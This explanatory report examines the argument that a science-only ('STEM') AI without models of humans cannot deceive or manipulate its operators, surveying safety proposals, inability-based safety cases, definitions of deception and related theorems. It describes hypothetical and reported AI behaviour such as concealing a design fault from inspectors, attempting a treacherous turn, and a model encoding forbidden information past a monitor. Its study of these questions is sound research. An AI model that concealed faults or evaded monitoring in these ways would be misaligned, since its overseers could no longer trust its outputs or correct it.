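# The argument that a science-only AI without models of humans cannot deceive or manipulate

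## What a science-only AI is and what its proposers claimed

A science-only AI is a proposed system that learns science, engineering and mathematics but nothing about people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called it "STEM AI", and this report treats the two names as equivalent. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A long-standing worry in the field is that developers judge a system mostly by what it shows them, so a system able to mislead them could pass their tests while pursuing something they never intended. A few researchers have suggested reducing this risk by building systems that never learn how people think, reasoning that such systems should be bad at tricking them.

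A science-only AI might, for example, do nothing but design proteins. A chemist enters the shape of a target molecule, the system returns a sequence of amino acids that should bind to it, and a laboratory makes and tests the protein. If a fault in training led the system to favour sequences that do something other than what the chemist asked for, it would need a good deal of information unrelated to proteins to get such a sequence past the laboratory on purpose. It would have to represent that somebody reads its output and acts on it, and predict which tests the laboratory runs, which oddities a chemist would notice, and what a chemist concludes when the tests find nothing wrong. Data on protein structures and binding strengths contain very little of this information.

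A theorem prover is an even clearer example, because its training can consist of proposing statements, searching for proofs and having a mechanical checker accept or reject each step. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described mathematics as a closed system in which an AI needs no data and can keep making conjectures and trying to prove them, much as the Go program AlphaGo could play against itself. Hinton was discussing how good AI will become at mathematics, not safety. But a prover built this way would not need any human-written text, and it is hard to see how it would learn a model of its users.

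### The terms

A human model is any internal representation that a system can use to predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. A crude regularity, such as "reviewers accept short proofs more often", counts as a human model, and so does a detailed simulation of one person's reasoning. Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, discuss human models in their February 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their example is a highly accurate machine-learned model of whether people would say yes or no to a description of some outcome. They point out that such a model tracks approval, which can differ from what people would want on reflection.

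Deception can be functional or intentional. Functional deception is behaviour that produces false beliefs in others and persists because it does so, whether or not the system represents those beliefs. If a laboratory kept retraining its protein-design AI on the sequences its chemists rated highest, and some of those sequences were rated highly because of a flaw in the test, the AI could end up deceiving the chemists in this sense without knowing that chemists exist. Intentional deception is behaviour that a system chooses because it expects the behaviour to cause a false belief in someone. The AI would be deceiving intentionally if it gave the laboratory a bad sequence because it expected the chemists to believe the sequence was good.

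Manipulation is steering a person's choices by exploiting how they think, outside their awareness or against their interests. It need not involve a falsehood, since flattery or a well-timed true remark can be enough.

In a treacherous turn, the case that safety researchers fear most, a system behaves well while it is weak or watched, then acts on other goals once it can succeed. Good behaviour during testing would then be no evidence of good behaviour later. Many safety proposals therefore add transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a system's internal computation to see what it is reasoning about, so that developers can check the system without relying on its behaviour.

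### Three proposals

The oldest version of the idea is probably in *Behaviorist genie*, an undated entry by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks as its user sets them. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would understand material objects and technology extremely well but would model minds only within an approved class of models. The restriction covers its users' minds, other AIs, distant civilisations and, to some extent, the genie's own workings.

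Yudkowsky sketches two designs. One is a system, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and routes it to the approved models. The other is a system of known algorithms that does not improve itself and that its builders have made bad at modelling people. Enforcing either restriction is a hard problem. The expected gains include keeping the genie from manipulating its programmers and making self-improvement somewhat harder for it to reach, while leaving it able to change the course of events through what it does in the material world. Yudkowsky calls this "possibly a good idea" but expects that most of the work of making a genie safe would remain, including corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown from its operators.

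In an unsigned comment below the entry, a commenter doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also questions the safety gain, arguing that if developers have an AI more or less under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and the fault will probably surface some other way. This is a serious objection to a plan that relies only on the AI's ignorance of minds. It has less force against Arbital's version, in which that ignorance replaces only part of the safety work and makes the rest easier.

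Kumar and Garrabrant ask for engineering work on AI systems that aren't taught about human preferences, though they propose no particular system. They observe that nearly all the practical safety research of their day taught AI systems about these preferences, through approval, demonstrations or other feedback. They say researchers can favour lines of development in which human models are less likely to arise by default. For example, they think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to acquire a human model than an AI trained on human text and video. Researchers can also work on safety methods that need no human model, such as secure containment or ways to measure a system's side effects, so that the methods are ready if someone builds a highly capable AI without human models.

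Kumar and Garrabrant expect much of the benefit to be greater trust in results. Their example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, that designs a mass transit network for a new city. If the system knows nothing about what impresses people and its design still looks good to human reviewers, that is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming mistakes to be less dangerous. Developers may implement a sound theory badly, but the worst results of such a mistake, they argue, depend on information about people that a system without human models would not have. One danger they discuss is manipulation. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could turn a system that predicts people into one that uses its predictions against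 them. They also give reasons unrelated to deception. One, which Yudkowsky shares, is the worry that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious and have moral standing, so that mistreating it would be wrong.

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the idea into a training procedure in May 2020 and referred readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the fuller case. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems and use transparency tools to make sure it was not modeling anything outside those problems. Hubinger had in mind theorem proving and protein folding, on which machine learning had already made progress, and expected that solving such problems could bring enormous economic benefits and cure major illnesses.

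He also sees benefits beyond a reduced ability to trick people. He thinks that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes the model more likely to become agent-like itself and pursue aims. Leaving humans out should therefore make it easier to ensure either that the finished system runs no internal search for ways to reach a goal, or that any such search ignores the long-run consequences of its output. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a similar point about agent-like subsystems but thought the difference in risk was small.

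Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AI, trained to the limit, would likely have goals that conflict with those of humans, so good performance on STEM problems is not evidence that a model's goals are harmless. He also acknowledges that confining the model's attention to the sandbox does not fully remove the risk, because a model that considers only STEM problems could still create other models that consider more.

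### The graded claim and the strong claim

The three proposals agree on how strong a claim to make about deception. Hubinger writes that avoiding human models could ensure that a system lacks the ability to trick us "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour. This claim is about how much a system can deceive, and it compares the STEM AI with a system whose models of people are complex, so it does not settle what a system with a few simple models could do.

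Kumar and Garrabrant also make a comparative claim. They say that worrying activities such as breaking into secure systems, hiding intentions and outright manipulation are all "much easier" with a good psychological model of humans, because a system could use it to work out what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to different behaviour. This leaves open the possibility that a system could do these things without such a model. They also discuss the danger of being fooled by a good-looking design, and say explicitly that avoiding human models "does not avoid this problem altogether". They add that their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

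Yudkowsky's version is similar. The genie described on Arbital might even have a special model of some of its programmers' intentions, as long as the model isn't good enough for the genie to manipulate them psychologically. That condition only makes sense if some knowledge of people is harmless and the danger grows as the AI knows more about them.

The graded claim is that a system without human models is much less able to deceive or manipulate people than a system with them. The strong claim is that such a system cannot deceive or manipulate people at all. None of the three texts contains the strong claim, but it is easy to infer from a case like the theorem prover, since it seems plain that a system cannot lie to an audience it has no idea of. The strong claim would also matter more if it were true, because operators could take the system's good behaviour at face value and rule out any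 treacherous turn that depended on deceiving them.

A single example of a system that deceives people without a human model would refute the strong claim but not the graded one. The graded claim is harder to refute partly because it is weaker. Neither Hubinger nor Kumar and Garrabrant quantify the reduction or propose a way to measure it, and a very capable system might still be able to fool its operators after a large reduction in its deceptive ability. Hubinger's proposal fits the graded claim, since it still uses transparency tools to inspect the system, and some of that inspection would seem unnecessary if the strong claim were true.

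### Recent relatives of the argument

No known proposal from 2025 or 2026 bases its safety case on the absence of human models, though one may exist. Several recent proposals for scientific, narrow or tool-like AI sound similar to STEM AI but base their safety cases on other grounds.

The proposal closest in name to a science-only AI is Scientist AI, a research plan led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system without agency. It would estimate probabilities and explain observations, but it would have no goals and could not choose its output for any purpose other than accuracy. The plan does not keep the system ignorant of people. In TIME's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio writes that the system's model of the world might consist of the laws of physics or "what we know about human psychology".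 The system also learns from human text, and it must distinguish whether a statement is true from whether someone asserted it. To do that well, it has to make inferences about speakers who may be lying or mistaken, which amounts to having a model of humans.

Unlike STEM AI, which would lack the knowledge that manipulation requires, Scientist AI keeps that knowledge, and its design tries to remove any motive for using it. LawZero, the organisation behind Scientist AI, explains that training rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the real-world consequences of its answers. Rewarding consequences would create a feedback loop that could teach the system to manipulate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise warns that a faithful copy of a human scientist would bring along agency that nobody could control, as well as biases and possibly sycophancy.

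Proposals for "tool AI" rely on different limits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and in favour of powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He does not claim that such tools would be unable to manipulate, and he describes personalised persuasion, attention capture and manipulation as a significant threat even if nobody builds AGI. He sees an advantage in current language models because they understand what people want but lack the ability to plan elaborate deceptions, which is nearly the reverse of the STEM AI idea. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes a similar case for controllable tools, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*. One of his examples is AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, which he considers safe because it lacks generality and autonomy. His argument,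 as summarised there, does not rely on AlphaFold's lack of knowledge about people.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, come nearer to a reason based on missing abilities. They suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. They add that narrow systems would lack the wide range of skills needed to act autonomously in the world. They open by noting that the best systems at mathematics and coding are general ones that also know about Roman history and home cooking. This may help to explain why the older argument has few current advocates, since a developer who wanted a strong theorem prover in 2025 would ordinarily have started from a model already trained on a great deal of text about people.

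The most similar recent argument comes from work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) includes "inability arguments" among the possible grounds for such a case. In these, a developer argues that a system cannot manipulate people because it lacks abilities that manipulation requires. Knowledge of human psychology would be an obvious candidate. The conclusion can be as firm as the strong claim, but it applies only to a particular system and only while that system lacks those abilities. The paper also warns that extreme persuasive power might arise without targeted training, as a by-product of improvement in the component abilities.

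## The argument from missing knowledge to missing ability

The case for a science-only AI is an inability argument like those in safety cases. None of the three proposals sets the argument out step by step, but together with later discussion they supply three premises about deception:

1. Training that contains no human behaviour leaves a system without a human model.
2. The system does not acquire a human model later.
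3. Deceiving or manipulating people requires a human model.

If all three hold, the system cannot deceive or manipulate people, which is the strong claim. A fourth premise extends the argument from deception to catastrophe:

4. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals that its developers did not intend, has to deceive its operators in order to cause a catastrophe.

It would follow that a science-only AI could not cause a catastrophe, even if its goals were bad. Someone could accept the strong claim but reject premise 4, and still think the system is dangerous.

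The conclusions follow from the premises. Premises 1 and 2 together mean that the system never has a model of humans, and under premise 3, deception requires one. The argument does not depend on the converse, that a system with a model of humans will deceive. A chatbot could understand people very well and still be honest with them.

Each premise also has a weaker version, and the weaker versions of premises 1 to 3 are enough for the graded claim.

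| Premise | Version without exceptions | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training leaves no human model | The system ends training with no way at all to predict people | The system ends training with only crude and patchy human models |
| 2. The system acquires none later | It stays ignorant however long it runs and whatever its users give it | Its human models stay crude for as long as operators rely on its ignorance |
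| 3. Deception requires a human model | Every form of deception and manipulation requires one | Most forms become much harder as the human model gets worse |
| 4. Catastrophe requires deception | Every route to catastrophe runs through deceiving the operators | Many of the likeliest routes do |

The weaker version of premise 3 also tacitly assumes that deceptive ability falls roughly in proportion to knowledge of people. Suppose a system could get a bad design past a laboratory knowing only that reviewers rarely repeat a test that came out clean. Its developers could then remove nine tenths of what it knows about people without making this deception any harder. Kumar and Garrabrant's observation that a good psychological model makes deception much easier is plausible, but a developer can't tell from it how much knowledge of people would have to be removed.

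Premise 3 is close to true by definition for intentional deception, since a system cannot expect to cause a false belief in someone without representing that belief in some way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise states that deception requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. Functional deception fits the premise less well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a weed that evolved to look like a crop and so fooled the people weeding the field, without reasoning about anything.

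The reviewers' main worry applies to premise 2. Theory of mind is useful in many products, even ordinary chat, so while a safety case is in force, the developer will be working to add some of the abilities that the case assumes are missing. The reviewers conclude that such a case needs a well-supported account of when it expires. The developer of a science-only AI would have promised to leave theory of mind out, but its customers might still want it.

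### Shah's statement of the case

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, combined premises 3 and 4 in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. As he put it, a STEM AI isn't really thinking about humans and doesn't know about them, so it will not succeed at a treacherous turn, which would require modelling humans. Shah said he "mostly" accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than humans. He thought the STEM AI approach was unlikely to work out and preferred to improve human oversight of AI systems, so his agreement is better evidence for the argument than an advocate's would be.

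Shah spoke of a successful treacherous turn, which does not rule out failed ones. A system with harmful goals and a poor grasp of people might try to hide something and do it badly. Its operators could then notice the attempt, stop the system and look for the fault. On this reading, the argument gives some assurance that bad behaviour will be visible, provided the first failed attempt does little damage, but no assurance that a science-only AI will behave well.

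Shah no longer accepted the argument when it was applied to systems of unlimited intelligence. A system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn. This objection to premise 2 gets stronger as the system becomes more capable. Garrabrant replied that he meant the approach to be used only for a limited period, during which such a system might produce technology that made a safer approach possible.

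Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers the same inference from missing knowledge to missing ability for a different failure in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. In his example, people train a system by asking it questions and rewarding the answers they judge to be right. The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a human would say and give that answer even when it is false. If the developers hid enough information about humans, the second strategy would be harder to learn, and the system might learn to answer honestly instead.

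Christiano thinks hiding the information probably isn't a good solution, partly because some of it will leak through objects people have made, which reveal something about how people reason. He also compares the plan to "security through obscurity", a defence that works only while an attacker remains ignorant of certain facts. Here, an increasingly sophisticated machine-learning system would have to remain ignorant. He would prefer methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans. His objection does not show that the inference is invalid, and he allows that moderate leakage might be fine.

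### Goals, knowledge and actions

What a system does depends on its goals, on what it knows and on the actions open to it. Decision theory represents this with a simple formula. From a set of available actions A, an ideal agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s).

Here s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s if it takes action a, and U(s) measures how well that outcome serves its goals. Real neural networks may not calculate anything like this sum, but the formula shows three ways a developer could intervene. The developer could change U by training the system to have the right goals, shrink A, the set of available actions, by letting the system output only amino-acid sequences, for example, or restrict P by keeping the system ignorant of people.

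Restricting P prevents intentional deception because a system with no representation of its operators' beliefs cannot distinguish the outcome where they think a design is sound from the outcome where they have found its flaw. It therefore cannot assign the two outcomes different probabilities, and it has no reason to prefer an action that hides the flaw over one that reveals it.

The system's goal, U, stays the same. This is why Hubinger can think that the best STEM AIs would probably have goals that conflict with human goals and still see value in keeping them ignorant of humans. The unchanged goal also makes the protection fragile. If the system later learns that it has operators, and that they can be wrong, it needs no further training to start preferring concealment, because it already has the goal that makes concealment worthwhile.

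The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a fuller list of the abilities that deception draws on. The perceptual abilities are self-knowledge, a model of the world, theory of mind and situational awareness, which means an understanding of one's own context, training and deployment. The planning abilities are long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness, and the abilities used for acting are persuasion and tool use. Purely scientific training is meant to leave out theory of mind and most of situational awareness and persuasion. It would not limit long-term planning, and hard engineering problems would probably improve it. The system's safety therefore depends on a few missing abilities, and a missing ability prevents deception only if deception requires it.

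### A circuit with a hidden fault

Suppose a company uses a science-only AI to design voltage regulators, and a mistake in training has given the system the goal of getting as many of its designs manufactured as possible. One of its designs performs well in simulation but overheats after about a thousand hours of use. The company's engineers would reject it if they knew. The system would gain by hiding the fault, but to choose concealment for that reason it would have to know all of the following:

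- The circuit will overheat after about a thousand hours.
- Somebody inspects the designs and decides which ones the factory makes.
- The inspectors do not want a regulator that overheats, and would reject this one if they learned of the fault.
- The inspectors don't know about the fault yet, and what they come to believe depends partly on what the system gives them.
- Their tests last less than a thousand hours, or would miss the fault for some other reason.
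- They will not become suspicious if the documentation leaves out the long-run temperature figures.

Training on circuits teaches the system that the regulator will overheat. Everything else on the list concerns the inspectors or their procedures. A system that knew nothing about either would still have the goal of getting its design manufactured, but it would have no reason to leave out the temperature figures. If the format called for those figures, the engineers would read them and reject the design.

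The length of the tests is a less clear case, because a test is a physical procedure as well as something people do. If the training data recorded which past designs had failed inspection, the system could learn that faults appearing before five hundred hours lead to rejection and later ones don't. It might then come to favour designs that fail late, even if it had no representation of an inspector. That would be functional deception, and it wouldn't require the other knowledge on the list. The list is also accurate only if nobody supplies the missing knowledge by accident. An engineer who pasted the company's test manual into the system's input, hoping for designs that met the standard, would supply much of it.

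*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a similar list of the abilities needed for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The system must be able to realise that a party with opposing goals can use oversight to affect whether the system achieves its own goals. It must also be able to find a response, such as playing along for the time being or trying to change the other party's goals. The list doesn't specify that this party is human, so a system that understood agents in general might have these abilities without knowing anything about people in particular.

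*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out an inability argument as numbered claims about a coding agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5. Two of the claims are that a misaligned AI can cause unacceptable harm by scheming only if it has both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the coding agent does not have both. The argument also lists an assumption that its definition of situational awareness is complete, and an objection that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. The inability argument is only one part of the paper's safety case, and the paper predicts that future versions will drop it.

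The circuit example faces the same two difficulties. If a developer showed that the system lacked every item of knowledge about the inspectors, that would rule out concealment by the method described. The developer would still have to show that no other method would work with less knowledge.

### What a bug can aim at

*Thoughts on Human Models* develops Kumar and Garrabrant's point that programming mistakes are less dangerous in a system without human models. It considers all the systems that differ from an intended design only by a bug or a misunderstanding. Developers may end up with any of these systems, so ideally all of them would be safe.

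A bug changes how a system's knowledge affects its behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want that knowledge to have low mutual information with human preferences, meaning that it reveals little about them. For knowledge K and preferences V, mutual information equals H(V) − H(V | K), the uncertainty about V minus the uncertainty that remains after learning K. If this value is close to zero, a bug can still make the system do the wrong thing, but what it does will have little to do with what people care about.

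Their toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so it minimises what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would try to fail at them, while one meant to satisfy people's preferences would look for whatever people want least.

Seven months after their essay appeared, OpenAI reported an accident of nearly this kind. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers saw four continuations at a time and chose the best. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. Because training for a high score can lead a language model to produce nonsense, they added a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2.

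The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), gives the ideal result of this training as

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here ρ(y | x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 continues text x with y, r is the predicted human rating, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model π should write text that the original model could plausibly have written, but strongly favour text that people rate highly.

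A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two errors together left the pull towards natural language in place. In effect, r became −r in the formula while ρ stayed the same, so the training favoured fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The researchers had told the labelers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations very low, even if their tone was cheerful. The model soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening it was given. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out when the training had finished.

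The accident supports Kumar and Garrabrant's point well. The bug produced such a bad result because the reward model contained accurate information about what people dislike. Without that information, a sign error could not have steered the system toward it. Learning this information also took little human feedback. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for labelers to prefer the correctly trained model to the original 88% of the time on the positive-tone task, although GPT-2 had already learned a great deal from human-written text.

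The GPT-2 accident is weaker as evidence about deception, because anyone who looked at the model's output would have known that something was wrong. A closer parallel would be a system that predicts which explanations will confuse an engineer so that it can avoid them. If one sign were reversed, it would look for the most confusing explanation. Kumar and Garrabrant have this sort of neighbouring design in mind when they place human modelling close to manipulation, but the accident did not produce one. Moreover, some disastrous bugs require no information about people's minds. A drug-design program with the wrong sign on its toxicity penalty would search for poisons using only its knowledge of chemistry.

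Kumar and Garrabrant describe another danger, which could arise even if the developers encoded human values correctly. Someone who wanted to control a system that aims to satisfy people's values could threaten to harm what it values unless it complied, so a security failure would be enough to cause trouble. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would offer much less leverage over anything people care about.

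### Agents inside the model

The last supporting argument concerns the system's goals, which ignorance of people does not otherwise affect. People choose many of their actions by thinking ahead to the consequences, and a system that has to predict those choices may do some of the same thinking. For instance, a program that predicts a strong chess player's next move would do well to search for good moves itself, and the stronger the player, the more it would resemble a chess program.

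Kumar and Garrabrant make the general point that trying to predict reasoners of this sort can become a search through possibilities that include other such reasoners. Training might therefore produce a predictor that contains a planner, possibly with its own aims. Hubinger describes a related problem with microscope AI, a different proposal in which people study what a predictive model has learned but never let it act. He thinks that if a model of the world can answer questions about the best action for an agent in a given situation, it quite likely has to run an optimisation algorithm to find the answer.

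Kumar and Garrabrant think that leaving out human models makes unwanted planning only slightly less likely to arise, while Hubinger hopes it could make such planning easier for a developer to prevent. Both could be right, even if prevention became much easier. None of the three authors offers a measurement.

There is good reason to expect a small effect. Scientific work also requires search. A circuit designer looks for layouts that meet a specification, and a theorem prover looks for proofs. A system could become very good at planning by practising on these problems alone. Science also includes reasoning about agents, since game theory and decision theory are branches of mathematics about how agents choose. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant called reasoning about agents in general scary, though less so than reasoning about humans, and he was unsure whether a system could do anything very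 powerful without it. Shah thought that developers who wanted to exclude every kind of reasoning useful for a treacherous turn should probably exclude reasoning about agents too, which would mean excluding some mathematics from a system built to do mathematics.

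## Whether deceiving someone requires a model of them

Whether deception requires a model of humans, as premise 3 states, depends mostly on how deception is defined. Philosophers usually require intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists two elements of their definition, a false belief caused in another and an intention or goal on the deceiver's part. Researchers who study animal signals often leave intention out and look at the signal's effect on its receiver. The premise is close to true by definition in the first sense and false in the second.

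### Intentional deception

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt gave a formal definition for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it for two agents, S and T, and a proposition φ. S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
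3. S does not believe that φ is true.

S does not have to lie, since a true statement or an omission can satisfy all three conditions. Starace and colleagues call the definition functional because an observer can test it from behaviour alone. But it requires intent, so it describes what this report calls intentional deception.

Condition 3 concerns the subject matter rather than the person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, sets a stricter standard by requiring the deceiver to privately hold an accurate representation of the truth. A science-only AI could easily meet even that standard. The AI that designed the faulty voltage regulator, for example, accurately represents that the circuit will overheat.

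Condition 1 is the one that involves a model of people. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. Suppose the regulator AI leaves the long-run temperature figures out of its documentation. If the engineers were certain to approve the design either way, the AI would have no reason to leave the figures out, so it intended their approval.

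Ward and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with one arrow from the agent's decision to the intended outcome and another from the outcome to the agent's utility. The graph describes the world as the agent represents it. The regulator AI can therefore intend the engineers' approval only if it represents that approval as depending on its own output. Such a representation predicts what people do, so it is a human model.

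The 2023 definition requires S to intend T's action, but not to represent T's belief. An AI that had learned which features of a document lead to approval could meet all three conditions without representing engineers as having beliefs. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were using a more demanding notion of deception when they said that it requires theory of mind.

Another of Ward and colleagues' examples shows why the premise is only close to true by definition. Louis wants to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he nervously loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. A science-only AI that learned to favour designs that pass inspection, without representing an inspector, could be in a similar position. It is debatable whether the AI would then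 be deceiving the engineers intentionally.

The broad definition of a human model covers this case, since knowing which designs pass inspection means predicting what people approve of. Counting even a crude rule about which designs pass as a human model makes premise 3 easier to defend, but it makes premise 1 much harder to satisfy because the developer has to remove more. The developer's job is easier if only representations of minds count, but then the AI could get bad designs past its engineers without having a human model.

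### Functional deception

Definitions that leave out intention need some other way to separate deception from error, and they usually rely on benefit. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts Searcy and Nowicki's definition for animal communication, so that an untrue signal counts as an error if it brings the AI no benefit. The survey *AI Deception* similarly describes a signaler who benefits from an action that a receiver takes because of a false belief. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids intent because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

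Even functional deception requires more than a misleading output. The output must also persist because it succeeds in misleading. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and conceals it. But nothing selects the false report for its effect on anyone, and the system would produce it at the same rate if nobody ever believed it.

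*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses the stick insect as an example of passive deception, in which an organism cannot stop sending a misleading signal. Predators mistake the insect for a twig. They eat fewer of the insects that look most like twigs, so those insects leave more offspring, and the resemblance improves over generations. The insect does not need to represent a predator or know what a twig is. Like the weed that evolved to resemble a crop, it is a counterexample to premise 3 if the premise covers functional deception.

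A defender of the premise could reply that the insect's body contains information about predators, since someone who studied its shape and colour could infer what predators overlook. That is true, and it suggests a weaker principle, that information about the deceived has to enter the deceiver somehow. But this information isn't a model, because the insect cannot use it to predict anything. The weaker principle would also give a developer little reassurance, because selection can supply the information without any training data about people. This could happen when people judge a system's outputs and keep the ones they like.

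Smith and colleagues separate passive deception from two more flexible kinds, conditioned and tactical, following a framework that Mitchell and Thompson developed for animals in 1986. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but is still a reflex or a habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden once its owner lets it out, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to affect someone else's state of mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. Smith and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on whining, it probably isn't tracking what the owner believes.

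The same distinction applies to machines. A generative adversarial network contains a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. Training adapts the generator until its images fool the discriminator, but the generator does not decide to fool anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which carried the information past the monitor. It might have planned this or acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues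 would guess it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

Robots can evolve signals in much the same way as animals. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes a 2007 experiment in which Floreano and colleagues evolved small colonies of robots that had to find food. The arena also contained poison, which the robots could not distinguish from food. Colonies whose robots could signal to each other visually performed significantly better. Each robot needs only an inherited rule, shaped by evolution, that links what it senses to what it signals and where it moves.

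A set-up of this kind can favour false signals if the robots compete with each other. A robot that happens to signal beside poison draws its rivals away from the food and leaves more descendants, without representing its rivals at all. The advantage has a limit, though. Suppose food is worth f to a robot, poison costs it c, and a fraction q of all signals mark food. Following signals pays only while

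q · f > (1 − q) · c.

If f and c are equal, robots gain nothing on average from following signals once half the signals are false. Selection then favours robots that ignore signals, and the deception stops working. So a deceiver that only repeats a fixed behaviour depends on an audience that does not adapt to it.

Manipulation can also require little knowledge of its target. Ward and colleagues describe a system that recommends videos to a user who prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The user watches anything that matches this preference and anything addictive, and the system scores 1 whenever the user watches. The system can get a perfect score by matching the user's taste or by always offering addictive videos, but only the first strategy uses information about this particular user. If the developers hid the user's preference, a system that guessed between comedy and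 drama would score 0.5 on average, while one that offered addictive videos would still score 1. The system must still have learned, perhaps by trial and error, that addictive videos keep people watching, so it has a crude human model. But in this example, making that model worse by hiding the user's preference does not make manipulation harder, as the weaker version of premise 3 assumes it would.

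### Theorems about agents and models

Better support for the premise comes from theorems about what a competent agent has to know. The oldest is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state, as a thermostat does with a room. Their 1970 paper was titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If they had literally proved this, anyone who could reliably control a person's choices would have to contain a model of that person.

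The theorem is much weaker than its title. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that it establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that the regulator always does the same thing in the same state. The function may even be constant. A parking brake holds a car still on any slope by doing the same thing every time, and under the theorem it would count as a model of the car. A fixed trick can also be described as a constant rule, so the theorem cannot rule out fixed tricks.

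Richens and Everitt prove a more informative result. They represent the environment as a causal network, which specifies how likely each variable is to take each value given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Local interventions can change the environment by altering a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent knows what changed but isn't retrained. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule.

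If the agent's regret stays below δ under every mixture of such interventions, then in almost all environments of this kind its decision rules determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model is exact when δ is zero. If the agent is not optimal, the model can omit very weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

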